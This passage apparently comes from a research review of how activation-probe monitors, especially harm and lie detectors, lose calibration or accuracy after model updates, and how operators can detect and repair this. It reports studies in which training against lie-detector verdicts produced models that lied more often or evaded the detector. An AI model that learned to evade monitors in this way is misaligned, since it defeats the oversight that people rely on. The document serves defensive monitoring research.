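The rate rises proportionally less with a looser threshold. The same one-standard-deviation shift raises a 5% rate fivefold, to 26%, and a 1% rate ninefold. In Shire and Kim's comparisons, 11 of the 18 monitors failed with a 1% target and 6 with a 5% target.

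Shire and Kim tested this explanation without assuming normal scores. Their two-moment model takes each benign prompt's old score x and rescales it to the new mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁:

predicted new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

It then counts how many predicted scores reach T. Across 63 combinations of update and layer in the second phase, the predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90% of cases. A version that shifted the mean but kept the old spread was that close in 73%. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved noticeably, the figures were 77% and 41%. The model can explain a change only after the update, because it needs the updated checkpoint's scores to obtain μ₁ and σ₁.

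It is less certain why the mean moves. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on a general instruction dataset and, separately, on two safety datasets. On a logarithmic scale, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than five times as much after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the cleaner of the two safety datasets, as after general training. After 25 training steps, the worst layer's rate was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general training. The safety training had moved the average benign activation towards the probe's harmful side. The average error was largest after 25 of the 400 training steps, so longer training did not make it worse. However, each dataset had only one training run.

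### Distilled models and stages of post-training

Tsatsos tested a much larger change, DeepSeek's fine-tuning of four base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. The AUROC of frozen harm probes still barely fell on XSTest. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.042.

The threshold again did worse than the ranking. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. Changing the prompts could hurt performance as much as changing the model. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but on the same base models those thresholds caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. So if a deployed monitor's alarm rate changes after an update, a change in users' behaviour may be part of the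 cause.

A probe can also transfer well between checkpoints because it partly detects alarming words, and both checkpoints process the same words. On OR-Bench, a classifier that used only the prompt text had an AUROC of 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the base-model probes. The probes beat the text classifier by a clearer margin on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes.

Shire and Kim describe two anonymous papers from 2026 that test frozen monitors across post-training. *Fighting the Drift* tracks probes through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refit probes appears after SFT. *The Base Case* tests monitors on OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B with a threshold set for 5% false positives. It finds that the monitors' rankings hold up, but the threshold needed for that rate shifts. The shift is smaller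 when the update starts from a post-trained checkpoint than when it starts from the base model.

Shire and Kim's figures fit this pattern. At the four later steps they tested, two in OLMo-2 and two in Tülu 3, the false-positive rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. So a threshold set after SFT seems more likely to last through the remaining stages than one set on the base model. Reinforcement learning could still be an exception if it runs long enough. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's longer run, the frozen memory probe lost much of its accuracy. Tsatsos looked for models trained only with reinforcement learning, but their activations had barely moved from the base model's.

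All of these successors belong to closely related model families. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have activations of the same size but were trained separately, the probes for correct answers performed at chance. The same would probably happen with a new base model trained from scratch.

### Why AUROC fell in some studies but not in others

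Duan and Bakker and Louizos found that light fine-tuning often lowered a frozen probe's AUROC, while Shire and Kim and Tsatsos found almost no change. LoRA alone does not explain the difference, since Shire and Kim's LoRA fine-tunes lowered AUROC by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's. Shire and Kim say they cannot identify the cause from their records.

The choice of task explains part of the difference. Personal information accounts for 360 of Duan's 768 big drops, and neither Shire and Kim nor Tsatsos tested it. But big drops also occurred in over a third of Duan's cases for harmful requests, the property Shire and Kim measured.

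The choice of layer probably also matters. Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, selected layers where the probe or direction worked best, whereas Duan and Bakker and Louizos pooled six fixed layers. Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 away from their selected layer, but in eight of ten comparisons the largest drop at any layer was below 0.05.

The amount of training explains little of how much a probe degrades. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples hardly affected Tsatsos's probes, while 256 refusal examples lowered the scores of Bakker and Louizos's probes by 0.05 to 0.10.

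Token position looks like a better explanation. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt's tokens and Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text. Laubrock found that probes transfer much less well at the end of a prompt than within the text. When Shire and Kim read only the last template token, the AUROC fell by 0.048 for OLMo-2's move from base to SFT, just short of a big drop. Nobody has varied the token position while keeping everything else fixed, so this explanation remains a guess.

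How the probes were fitted may also have contributed. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts and used strong regularisation, while Duan had at most about 600 prompts per probe. A probe fitted on less data may rely more on incidental patterns that fine-tuning disturbs. Consistent with this, weaker regularisation increased the largest drop in Shire and Kim's study from 0.106 to 0.157.

These differences don't explain why Duan's refusal-compliance monitor hardly changed while the probes in Bakker and Louizos's test lost 0.05 to 0.08. Both used XSTest, and both studies included Qwen2.5-7B and fine-tuning on safety or refusal data. Details of the fine-tuning data or settings presumably matter more than one would guess from either study's labels for them.

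### What carries over to lie detectors

The threshold problem should carry over, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the scores measure. Bottman and Oblomkov saw it in a truth probe after reinforcement learning, and the drift that Nghiem and colleagues measured along an honesty direction would also cause it. In *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, another anonymous paper from 2026, Shire and Kim describe a similar result for probes that predict when a vision-language model is wrong.

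Lie detectors may have even less room for error. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on that model's activations to detect falsification, with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of the transcripts containing falsification when the threshold allowed 2% false positives on neutral turns, but only 19% when it allowed 1%. If the neutral scores are roughly normal, the two thresholds are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. An update that lowered all the scores by that much could cut detection by two-thirds with almost no effect on AUROC.

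Other detectors also catch few lies at strict thresholds. The main detector of Al Zami and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.906 across five datasets, but caught only 38% of lies when it flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers. Cooney and colleagues report that choosing a threshold for the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was unstable even on a single model. Small changes, such as using a different layer, greatly changed the share of lies it caught.

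Duan's percentages can't be used to predict how well a lie detector will hold up, because the four monitors differed too much from one another and lie detectors read a different kind of text. The harm monitors read the same prompts before and after the update, whereas a lie detector scores the model's own answers, which an update can change along with the activations. In a small check on 12 cases, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for monitors that read responses and by 0.030 for monitors that read prompts. A lie detector could therefore lose accuracy faster than the monitors in the main results did.

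Labels for lies are also less stable than labels for harmful requests. After the model changes, a false answer may no longer be a lie because the model now believes it, as in many of Slocum and colleagues' models. If a detector doesn't flag that answer, counting it as a miss would make a working detector look outdated.

A monitor can also seem outdated when the model has started to deceive in a different way. Jayabahu describes a 2025 study that applied probes trained on instructed deception to fine-tuned models that deceived without instruction. The probes worked on one model and failed on another, whose reasoning and final answers disagreed. Both the weights and the kind of deception had changed, so the failure does not show that the feature moved.

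A change in format can also make a monitor less reliable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that a truth probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly in chat settings. An operator who updates the model and its template together may therefore not know which change caused a failure.

A lie detector could also stay accurate on plain facts after an update but lose accuracy on the lies it is meant to catch. Ying and colleagues' truth probes did worse on sycophantic lies in chat models even when refitted on those models, so refitting a detector on the same true and false statements would not recover that loss. Testing a detector after an update therefore requires examples of the updated model telling the kinds of lies the detector is meant to catch.

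## How can an outdated monitor be detected and repaired?

An operator can detect most outdated monitors by running stored harmless cases through the updated model and counting how many the monitor flags. If that number has changed, resetting the threshold on the same cases restores the false-positive rate. If the monitor has also become worse at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones, it needs more than a new threshold. Most of the evidence comes from monitors for harmful prompts, and several repairs are harder to apply to lie detectors.

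| Remedy, cheapest first | What the operator needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Re-measure the false-positive rate | Stored harmless cases | Shows whether the threshold still works |
| Reset the threshold | The same cases | Restores the false-positive rate |
| Realign the activations | Unlabelled text, run through both checkpoints | Can restore the ranking |
| Use relative representations | Fixed reference examples, and a probe built on them before the update | Reduces the loss of ranking |
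| Refit the probe | Labelled cases of both kinds | Usually restores the ranking |

### Re-measuring the false-positive rate

Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update and layer, again treating a monitor as failed if its false-positive rate doubled or halved. Counting alarms on the stored prompts identified 94% of the failing monitors and wrongly flagged 11% of the working ones. Estimating the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores did about as well. A check based on AUROC found only 2% of the failures.

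Other warning signs are less useful. A standard statistical test for any change in the distribution of scores caught 97% of the failures, but it also flagged 46% of the working monitors. A classifier's confidence can be even more misleading. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a small drift in the embeddings that a safety classifier reads in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to chance, while its average confidence fell by only 14%.

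An operator with many monitors may not have time to recheck them all. Duan trained a model to predict which monitors an update would damage, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. When only 30% of the monitors could be rechecked, Duan's predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler selection methods did. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to check first, not to replace checking.

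The operator needs labelled harmful cases to measure how many the monitor now misses, because counting false alarms does not show this. Shire and Kim trained updates that lowered the monitor's scores for one category of harmful prompt. Some of these updates cut detection of that category by at least 10 percentage points without setting off either the AUROC check or the estimate of the false-positive rate. A further check on 47 to 99 labelled prompts per category caught all of these updates, though Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack. A lie detector would need a similar set of labelled examples for each kind of lie, such as sycophancy and sandbagging.

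### Resetting the threshold

Suppose an operator has 1,000 transcripts in which the model answered honestly, and wants a false-positive rate of 1%. The threshold is then the tenth-highest deception score, since ten of the 1,000 transcripts reach it. A different 1,000 transcripts would give a slightly different threshold. The standard error of the resulting false-positive rate is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.003

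or about 0.3 percentage points. In 95% of samples, the true rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Using 4,000 transcripts would halve the error.

Now suppose an update raises the honest transcripts' scores by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the old threshold flags about 34 of the 1,000 transcripts instead of 10. The operator runs the transcripts through the new model and moves the threshold to the new tenth-highest score. The false-positive rate returns to about 1%, with the same sampling error as before.

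The detection rate after the reset depends on how the update changed the lies' scores. Suppose that before the update the lies scored three standard deviations above the honest transcripts on average, with the same spread, so the monitor caught 75% of them. If the update also raises the lies' scores by half a standard deviation, the monitor still catches 75% after the reset. If the lies' scores don't change, it catches only 57%. The false-positive rate is 1% in both cases, so the honest transcripts alone can't show which has happened.

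Resetting the threshold worked well in Shire and Kim's first phase. Across nine comparisons, the average false-positive rate was 0.98–1.02 times its target with the stored prompts and 0.96–1.02 times with fresh prompts from the same population. Detection usually stayed close to its old level or rose above it. The exception was Mistral-7B's move from base to chat. On one dataset, detection had risen from 40% to 79% at the old threshold but fell to 35% after the reset. Most of the apparent gain had come from the monitor flagging more inputs of every kind.

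Setting the new threshold from live traffic instead requires no stored prompts, but it can fail when the share of harmful prompts changes. The operator chooses a threshold that makes the monitor flag the same share of traffic as before. This worked when harmful prompts made up 1% of traffic both before and after the update. When their share rose to 5%, the new threshold was too high and detection fell to between 21% and 32%. This is a serious flaw for a lie detector, because the update may itself change how often the model lies. If the new model lies more, the threshold rises to keep the number of alarms constant, which hides the increase.

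Shire and Kim describe a result from *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* showing that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update. A higher average score could mean that the scale has moved or that the cases have changed, and we can't always tell which from the scores alone.

### Honest transcripts are harder to reuse than harmless prompts

A lie detector scores a model's own answers, but the old model wrote the stored answers. If the new model would have answered differently, scoring it on the stored answers doesn't show how often the detector will flag the new model's own honest answers.

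The operator can have the new model answer the same questions again, but must then check that the new answers are honest. Even a few missed lies matter, because the threshold depends on the ten highest scores and lies tend to score high. In the example, if 10 of the 1,000 "honest" transcripts were ordinary lies, the reset threshold would cut detection from 75% to about 63%. If 50 were lies, detection would fall to about 20%. Shire and Kim measured the worst case by adding the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 harmless ones. After the reset, their monitors caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

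Mistakes on this scale are plausible, since about a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when they had another model check them. Using only easy factual questions would make honesty easier to verify, but those answers may score differently from the long conversations the detector has to monitor. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that a reset restores the false-positive rate only when the harmless inputs come from the population on which the operator validated the threshold.

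### Realigning the activations

A new threshold can't help if the update has scrambled the probe's ranking of examples. Realignment maps the new activations back towards the old ones before the frozen probe scores them. Fitting the map doesn't require labels. It does require running the same text through both checkpoints, so the operator must have kept the old checkpoint or its activations on that text.

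Duan tried realignment on 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but typical results far exceeded it. The monitor for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

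Duan does not specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried two methods. One was the Procrustes rotation used to compare checkpoints. The other was ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large entries. With the old activations in X and the new ones in Y, both centred, it finds the matrix A that minimises

‖YA − X‖² + α‖A‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They fitted both maps on stored harmless prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. They did this for nine comparisons in each of three groups: their first phase, their second phase and their own LoRA fine-tunes. With ridge, the false-positive rate ended up more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine comparisons in every group. With Procrustes, it did so in six, four and three of the nine.

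These results don't conflict with Duan's, because Duan measured whether realignment restored the ranking, while Shire and Kim also measured whether scores fell on the correct side of a fixed threshold. Their realigned probes all passed a test based on Duan's AUROC criteria. The frozen probes had already passed it, so in these cases there was no lost ranking to restore.

Ridge regression can preserve the ranking of scores but change how often the monitor raises an alarm, because its penalty tends to pull predictions towards the average. In the transcript example, suppose the map brings every score 20% closer to the honest mean. The order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But the standard deviation shrinks by 20%, so the old threshold goes from 2.33 to 2.91 standard deviations above the mean. The false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and detection falls from 75%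 to 54%.

Shrinkage may not be the whole explanation, because Shire and Kim's prediction of how much each map would narrow the scores failed. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) still gives the shrinkage explanation some support from a harder problem, moving probes between six separately developed models. Ridge maps matched the activations of the sentences used for fitting more closely than Procrustes maps did, but probes transferred with ridge maps worked less well. A map that fits the activations better is therefore not always a better repair. Alpman and Altun attribute the worse performance to ridge shrinking some directions much more than others, which distorts the direction the probe needs.

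An operator could realign the activations, then reset the threshold on the realigned scores. But realignment may not restore the ranking as reliably as Duan's perfect record suggests. In *Fighting the Drift*, Shire and Kim follow probes through post-training and report that realignment closed much of the gap to a refit probe, but sometimes left much of it open or did worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

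For truth and sycophancy, the best evidence comes from transfers between different models. Alpman and Altun's difference-of-means truth probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.82 on TruthfulQA after a Procrustes transfer, keeping 86% of the above-chance performance of probes fitted the same way on the target model. Among probes that predicted whether a model would change its answer to match the user's view, logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62 and difference-of-means probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

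Part of the difference is that a statement's truth is the same for every model, but two models often give in to the user on different questions. No map between activations can correct for that. The same problem could arise between two checkpoints of one model if training changes which questions it gives in on.

Truth-related probes can be hard to match between unrelated models. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.10 between the weights of Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B probes for truthfulness to a given context. Procrustes alignment raised the correlation only to 0.31. Successive checkpoints of one model should be easier to align because they start with the same coordinates.

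### Relative representations

Another approach is to build the monitor so that updates damage it less. A relative representation describes an activation by its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos use the angle between the activation h(x) and each anchor's activation h(aᵢ):

rᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) )

With 300 anchors, each activation becomes a list of 300 angles, and the probe is trained on those lists. A "local" version uses one layer, while a "global" version joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before computing the angles.

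Suppose, in two dimensions, that an activation lies 30 degrees from one anchor and 90 degrees from another. Rotating all three together leaves both angles unchanged, so a probe that uses only those angles would give the same output as before.

Bakker and Louizos tried this with probes for unsafe prompts, on the same refusal fine-tunes that had degraded their standard probes. On Qwen2.5-3B, global anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points of AUROC (out of 100), compared with 8 to 10 for standard probes. On Qwen2.5-7B, the anchored probes lost at most 1.2 points, compared with 4.8 to 8.1 for standard probes.

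However, this result can't be explained by rotations cancelling out. They would cancel only if the anchors were also run through the updated model, but the main results compared new activations with the old model's anchor activations. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors, the global probes did about as well in some settings and worse in others. For instance, on Qwen2.5-3B with 512 training examples, the loss under LoRA rose from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

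Much of the global probes' benefit may come from combining layers. They used six layers at once, while the standard results were averages over six single-layer probes. Local anchored probes, which also used one layer at a time, lost more than standard probes on Qwen2.5-7B, up to 13 points. Comparing the global probes with an ordinary probe fitted on all six layers together would show how much the anchors add.

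Relative representations also can't repair an existing monitor, because the probe has to be trained on the angles from the start. These results measure only AUROC, so they don't show that an old threshold would still work. An operator who uses the method would still need to re-measure the false-positive rate after each update.

### Refitting the probe with labels

Refitting appears to be the most dependable way to restore a monitor's ranking, given Duan's median recovery of 98%. It also takes little work if the old labels still apply. "Paris is in Egypt" remains false after an update, so an operator can refit a truth probe by running the stored statements through the new model. Alpman and Altun recommend refitting over transfer whenever the labelled texts are still available. Their transferred truth probe was only about as good as one fitted on 21 labelled examples from the target model.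 A refit probe has its own scale of scores, so it also needs a new threshold.

Labels for lies take much more work to collect, because the operator has to elicit lies from the new model and compare each one with the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it to lie. Lies can also be rare. At the 8.5% sycophancy rate that Ying and colleagues found in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the operator would need to ask about 5,900 questions to collect 500 sycophantic lies, before discarding any doubtful cases.

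Instructing the new model to lie would produce examples faster, but a detector trained on instructed lies may miss spontaneous ones. The operator must also keep some of the new lies out of the detector's training to measure the detection rate. With 50 test lies, a measured rate of 75% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a real fall from 75% to 65% could easily go unnoticed.

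## Does a lie detector stay valid when the model is trained on its verdicts?

A lie detector can stay valid after developers train a model on its verdicts, but only some of the evidence concerns lying. In the studies that refitted probes after such training, the new probes still separated the classes. Results for fixed probes vary, and one became unreliable. A low alarm count is also weaker evidence of honesty after such training.

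### Ageing by accident and ageing under pressure

When a model is updated in ordinary ways, any loss of accuracy in a lie detector is a side effect, because the training objective doesn't include the detector's scores. If labels or rewards depend on the detector's verdicts, training favours whatever lowers the score, which could be honesty or lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, connect this worry to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target.

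Training a model on a lie detector's verdicts can make the detector look worse even if the model's internal features stay the same. Suppose a model tells 100 lies in a test and the detector catches 90. If training removes those 90 and leaves the other ten, the detection rate falls from 90% to zero, though the activations for any given sentence may be the same as before. To find out whether the feature has changed, researchers need to compare the original probe with one refit after training, using a fixed set of examples.

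### Sending suspicious answers to trusted reviewers

Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, propose a protocol called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), which uses a detector only to decide who labels an answer. Developers fit a linear probe on a small set of answers labelled truthful or deceptive, then run it on the rest of their preference data. Answers that score above a threshold for deception go to an expensive, trusted reviewer. The others go to a cheap reviewer, who may believe a plausible lie. Developers then train a reward model on the resulting labels and use it to guide reinforcement learning.

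The experiments simulate both reviewers with fixed rewards: 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie the detector misses and −1 for a lie it flags. The chance that a label prefers the truthful answer is

P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

A missed lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie beats it 12% of the time.

The dataset contains 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, the system prompt tells a museum's AI assistant that a prized vase is probably counterfeit, and the curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala.

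Cundy and Gleave found that whether training made models honest depended on how many lies the detector caught during labelling. When it caught fewer than about 70%, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. When it caught 95%, the models lied in 8% of their answers. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also tended to make the models more honest. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

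Training can make a model more deceptive even when most labels mark the truthful answer as preferred. With a 70% detection rate, about 70% of pairs are labelled this way. In FAR.AI's follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained at that detection rate gave deceptive answers to 74% of test prompts, up from 30% before training.

### Why undetected deception fell with model size

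The follow-up ran SOLiD on Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The result for the largest model comes from a single training run. The decline was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. Qwen3 models showed a similar decline at detection rates of 90% and 99%.

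The detector caught 99% of lies in the labelling data but missed many in the final count, partly because the final count covers lies the trained model still tells. The final count also used a fixed score threshold of 0.999, which caught only about 80% of lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

Better detection explains only part of the decline, because larger models were more honest even before any of this training. The smallest models then gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. In most of the experiments, a model's deceptiveness just before reinforcement learning was about as good a predictor of its final undetected deception as the reward model's preference for undetected lies was.

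The probe read the original model's activations, so changes in the trained model's weights couldn't disrupt it. However, a developer who monitors this way has to run a second model. Probes refit on the trained models gave the same results.

The detector's accuracy depends more on the kind of lie. At its usual threshold, it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2% in the 70-billion-parameter one. It scored the spontaneous lie higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt in 53–72% of pairs, compared with 90–100% for instructed lies. The spontaneous lies came from the models before SOLiD training, so the training did not cause the detector to miss them. Many of these lies misled by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so some of the apparent misses may be responses whose label as lies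 is doubtful.

### False alarms when the data differ

SOLiD saves money only if the detector rarely sends honest answers to the expensive reviewer. FAR.AI tested this by fitting detectors on other datasets and setting each threshold to catch 90% of lies in the fine-tuning data. The shares of honest answers they flagged were:

| Data used to fit the detector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the fine-tuning data | 0.3% | 1.9% |
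| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements | 14% | not reported |

For every 10,000 honest answers from Llama, the matched detector would send 30 to trusted reviewers, and the one fitted on simple statements would send 1,400. With Qwen and MASK, reviewers would check at least 4,300. The mismatched detectors kept undetected deception about as low as the matched one, but *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* concludes that this many false alarms remove the savings.

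The same problem can arise when the detector's training examples come from a different model. When set to catch a high share of lies, a detector fitted on other models' answers flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's own truthful answers. Fitting it on Llama's own answers reduced these false positives. Each round of the protocol may change how the model writes, so developers who repeat it may need new examples for the detector each time.

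A simpler version of SOLiD rejects every flagged answer, so it penalises honest answers that are flagged by mistake. It still worked about as well as the full protocol, even with a mismatched detector that flagged roughly half of the honest answers.

### Probes as rewards

A probe's score can also be part of the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, subtracted a sycophancy score S from a reward model's score R:

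new reward = R − λS

They used the new reward to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen feedback on poems depended less on whether the user claimed to like the poem. But they did not update the language model's weights, so they did not test whether the probe would survive training.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did update the model's weights, using reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own factual errors. The rewards came from probes that estimated whether each attempt had succeeded. These probes relate to factual accuracy, not lying. As in SOLiD, they read the original model's activations during training.

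After training, Prasad and colleagues used the same probes to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. A separate model judged essentially the same share of corrections successful in both cases. The frozen probes therefore still ranked corrections usefully on the model trained with their scores. This was one training run, and choosing the best of several answers doesn't test whether an alarm threshold still works.

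When a frozen probe fails after such training, its use in the reward may not be the cause. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which put a deception probe in the reward for a coding task, reports that representations drifted with or without the probe penalty, and that strong enough penalties on both the probe's score and departures from the starting model could produce honest models. Training a second copy on the same task without the probe, then comparing how much the detector's accuracy fell on each copy, would be a fair test of whether the reward was responsible.

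### A test on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, directly compared frozen and refit probes in an exploratory study. They probed for toxicity, which is much easier to recognise from the text than dishonesty is. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small base model, to respond to toxic comments.

In the DPO runs, either probes or a text classifier chose the preferred answer from five candidates. In the SFT runs, the model trained on toxic comments, and two of the three runs added a penalty:

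loss = prediction loss + λ × probability of toxicity according to the probe

Wehner and Fritz then measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, frozen probes held out of training, and refit probes. For comparison, they also scored the training probes on the SFT run without a penalty.

| Training | Toxic answers | Training probes, frozen | Other probes, frozen | Refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
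| DPO, text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Toxicity stayed detectable in every run that used probes. The lowest detection scores came from the DPO run that used no probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on a probe's choices encourages the model to keep the feature that distinguishes the two answers. Another possibility is that the same text classifier both chose the answers in the run without probes and labelled the test answers. The toxic answers left after training may then have been borderline cases, which any probe would find harder.

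The differences are too small to strongly support either explanation. Each condition had one training run, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so a rate of 14% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The gap between 11% and 15% could easily be chance, and so could the three-point benefit of the penalty in SFT.

With the SFT penalty, the training probes lost a little AUROC and the refit probes did not. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the probe's scores but mostly preserved their order. If so, resetting the threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

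### Fixed and refit probes after stronger pressure

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a clearer failure, in which a harmfulness probe left fixed during such training became unreliable. Probes fitted to new checkpoints still separated harmful from harmless answers, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. For dishonesty, the paper tested refit probes on models trained with regularly updated probes, and they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

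Those dishonesty scores were measured on instructed lies like the ones used to fit the probes. On MASK's pressured lies, refit probes scored 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the original model. Training lowered the scores only slightly, but the probes were not good at detecting those lies even before training.

Results for frozen probes may differ partly because the studies took activations from different models. Prasad and colleagues, and Wehner and Fritz in their DPO runs, scored answers using the original model's activations, and their frozen probes still worked well after training. In the SFT runs with a penalty, and in the study where the fixed probe became unreliable, the probe used activations from the model being trained. These studies also differ in feature, model size and training strength, so the pattern is only suggestive.

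Whichever model the probe reads, developers need a way to check for lies that is not used in training. FAR.AI used a separate language model that could compare each answer with the facts in the prompt. This works because every lie in its dataset contradicts the prompt, but for the same reason, a monitor reading only the text could catch those lies. A probe would be most useful for catching lies about information that appears nowhere in the conversation, and FAR.AI has not yet tested SOLiD on such lies.
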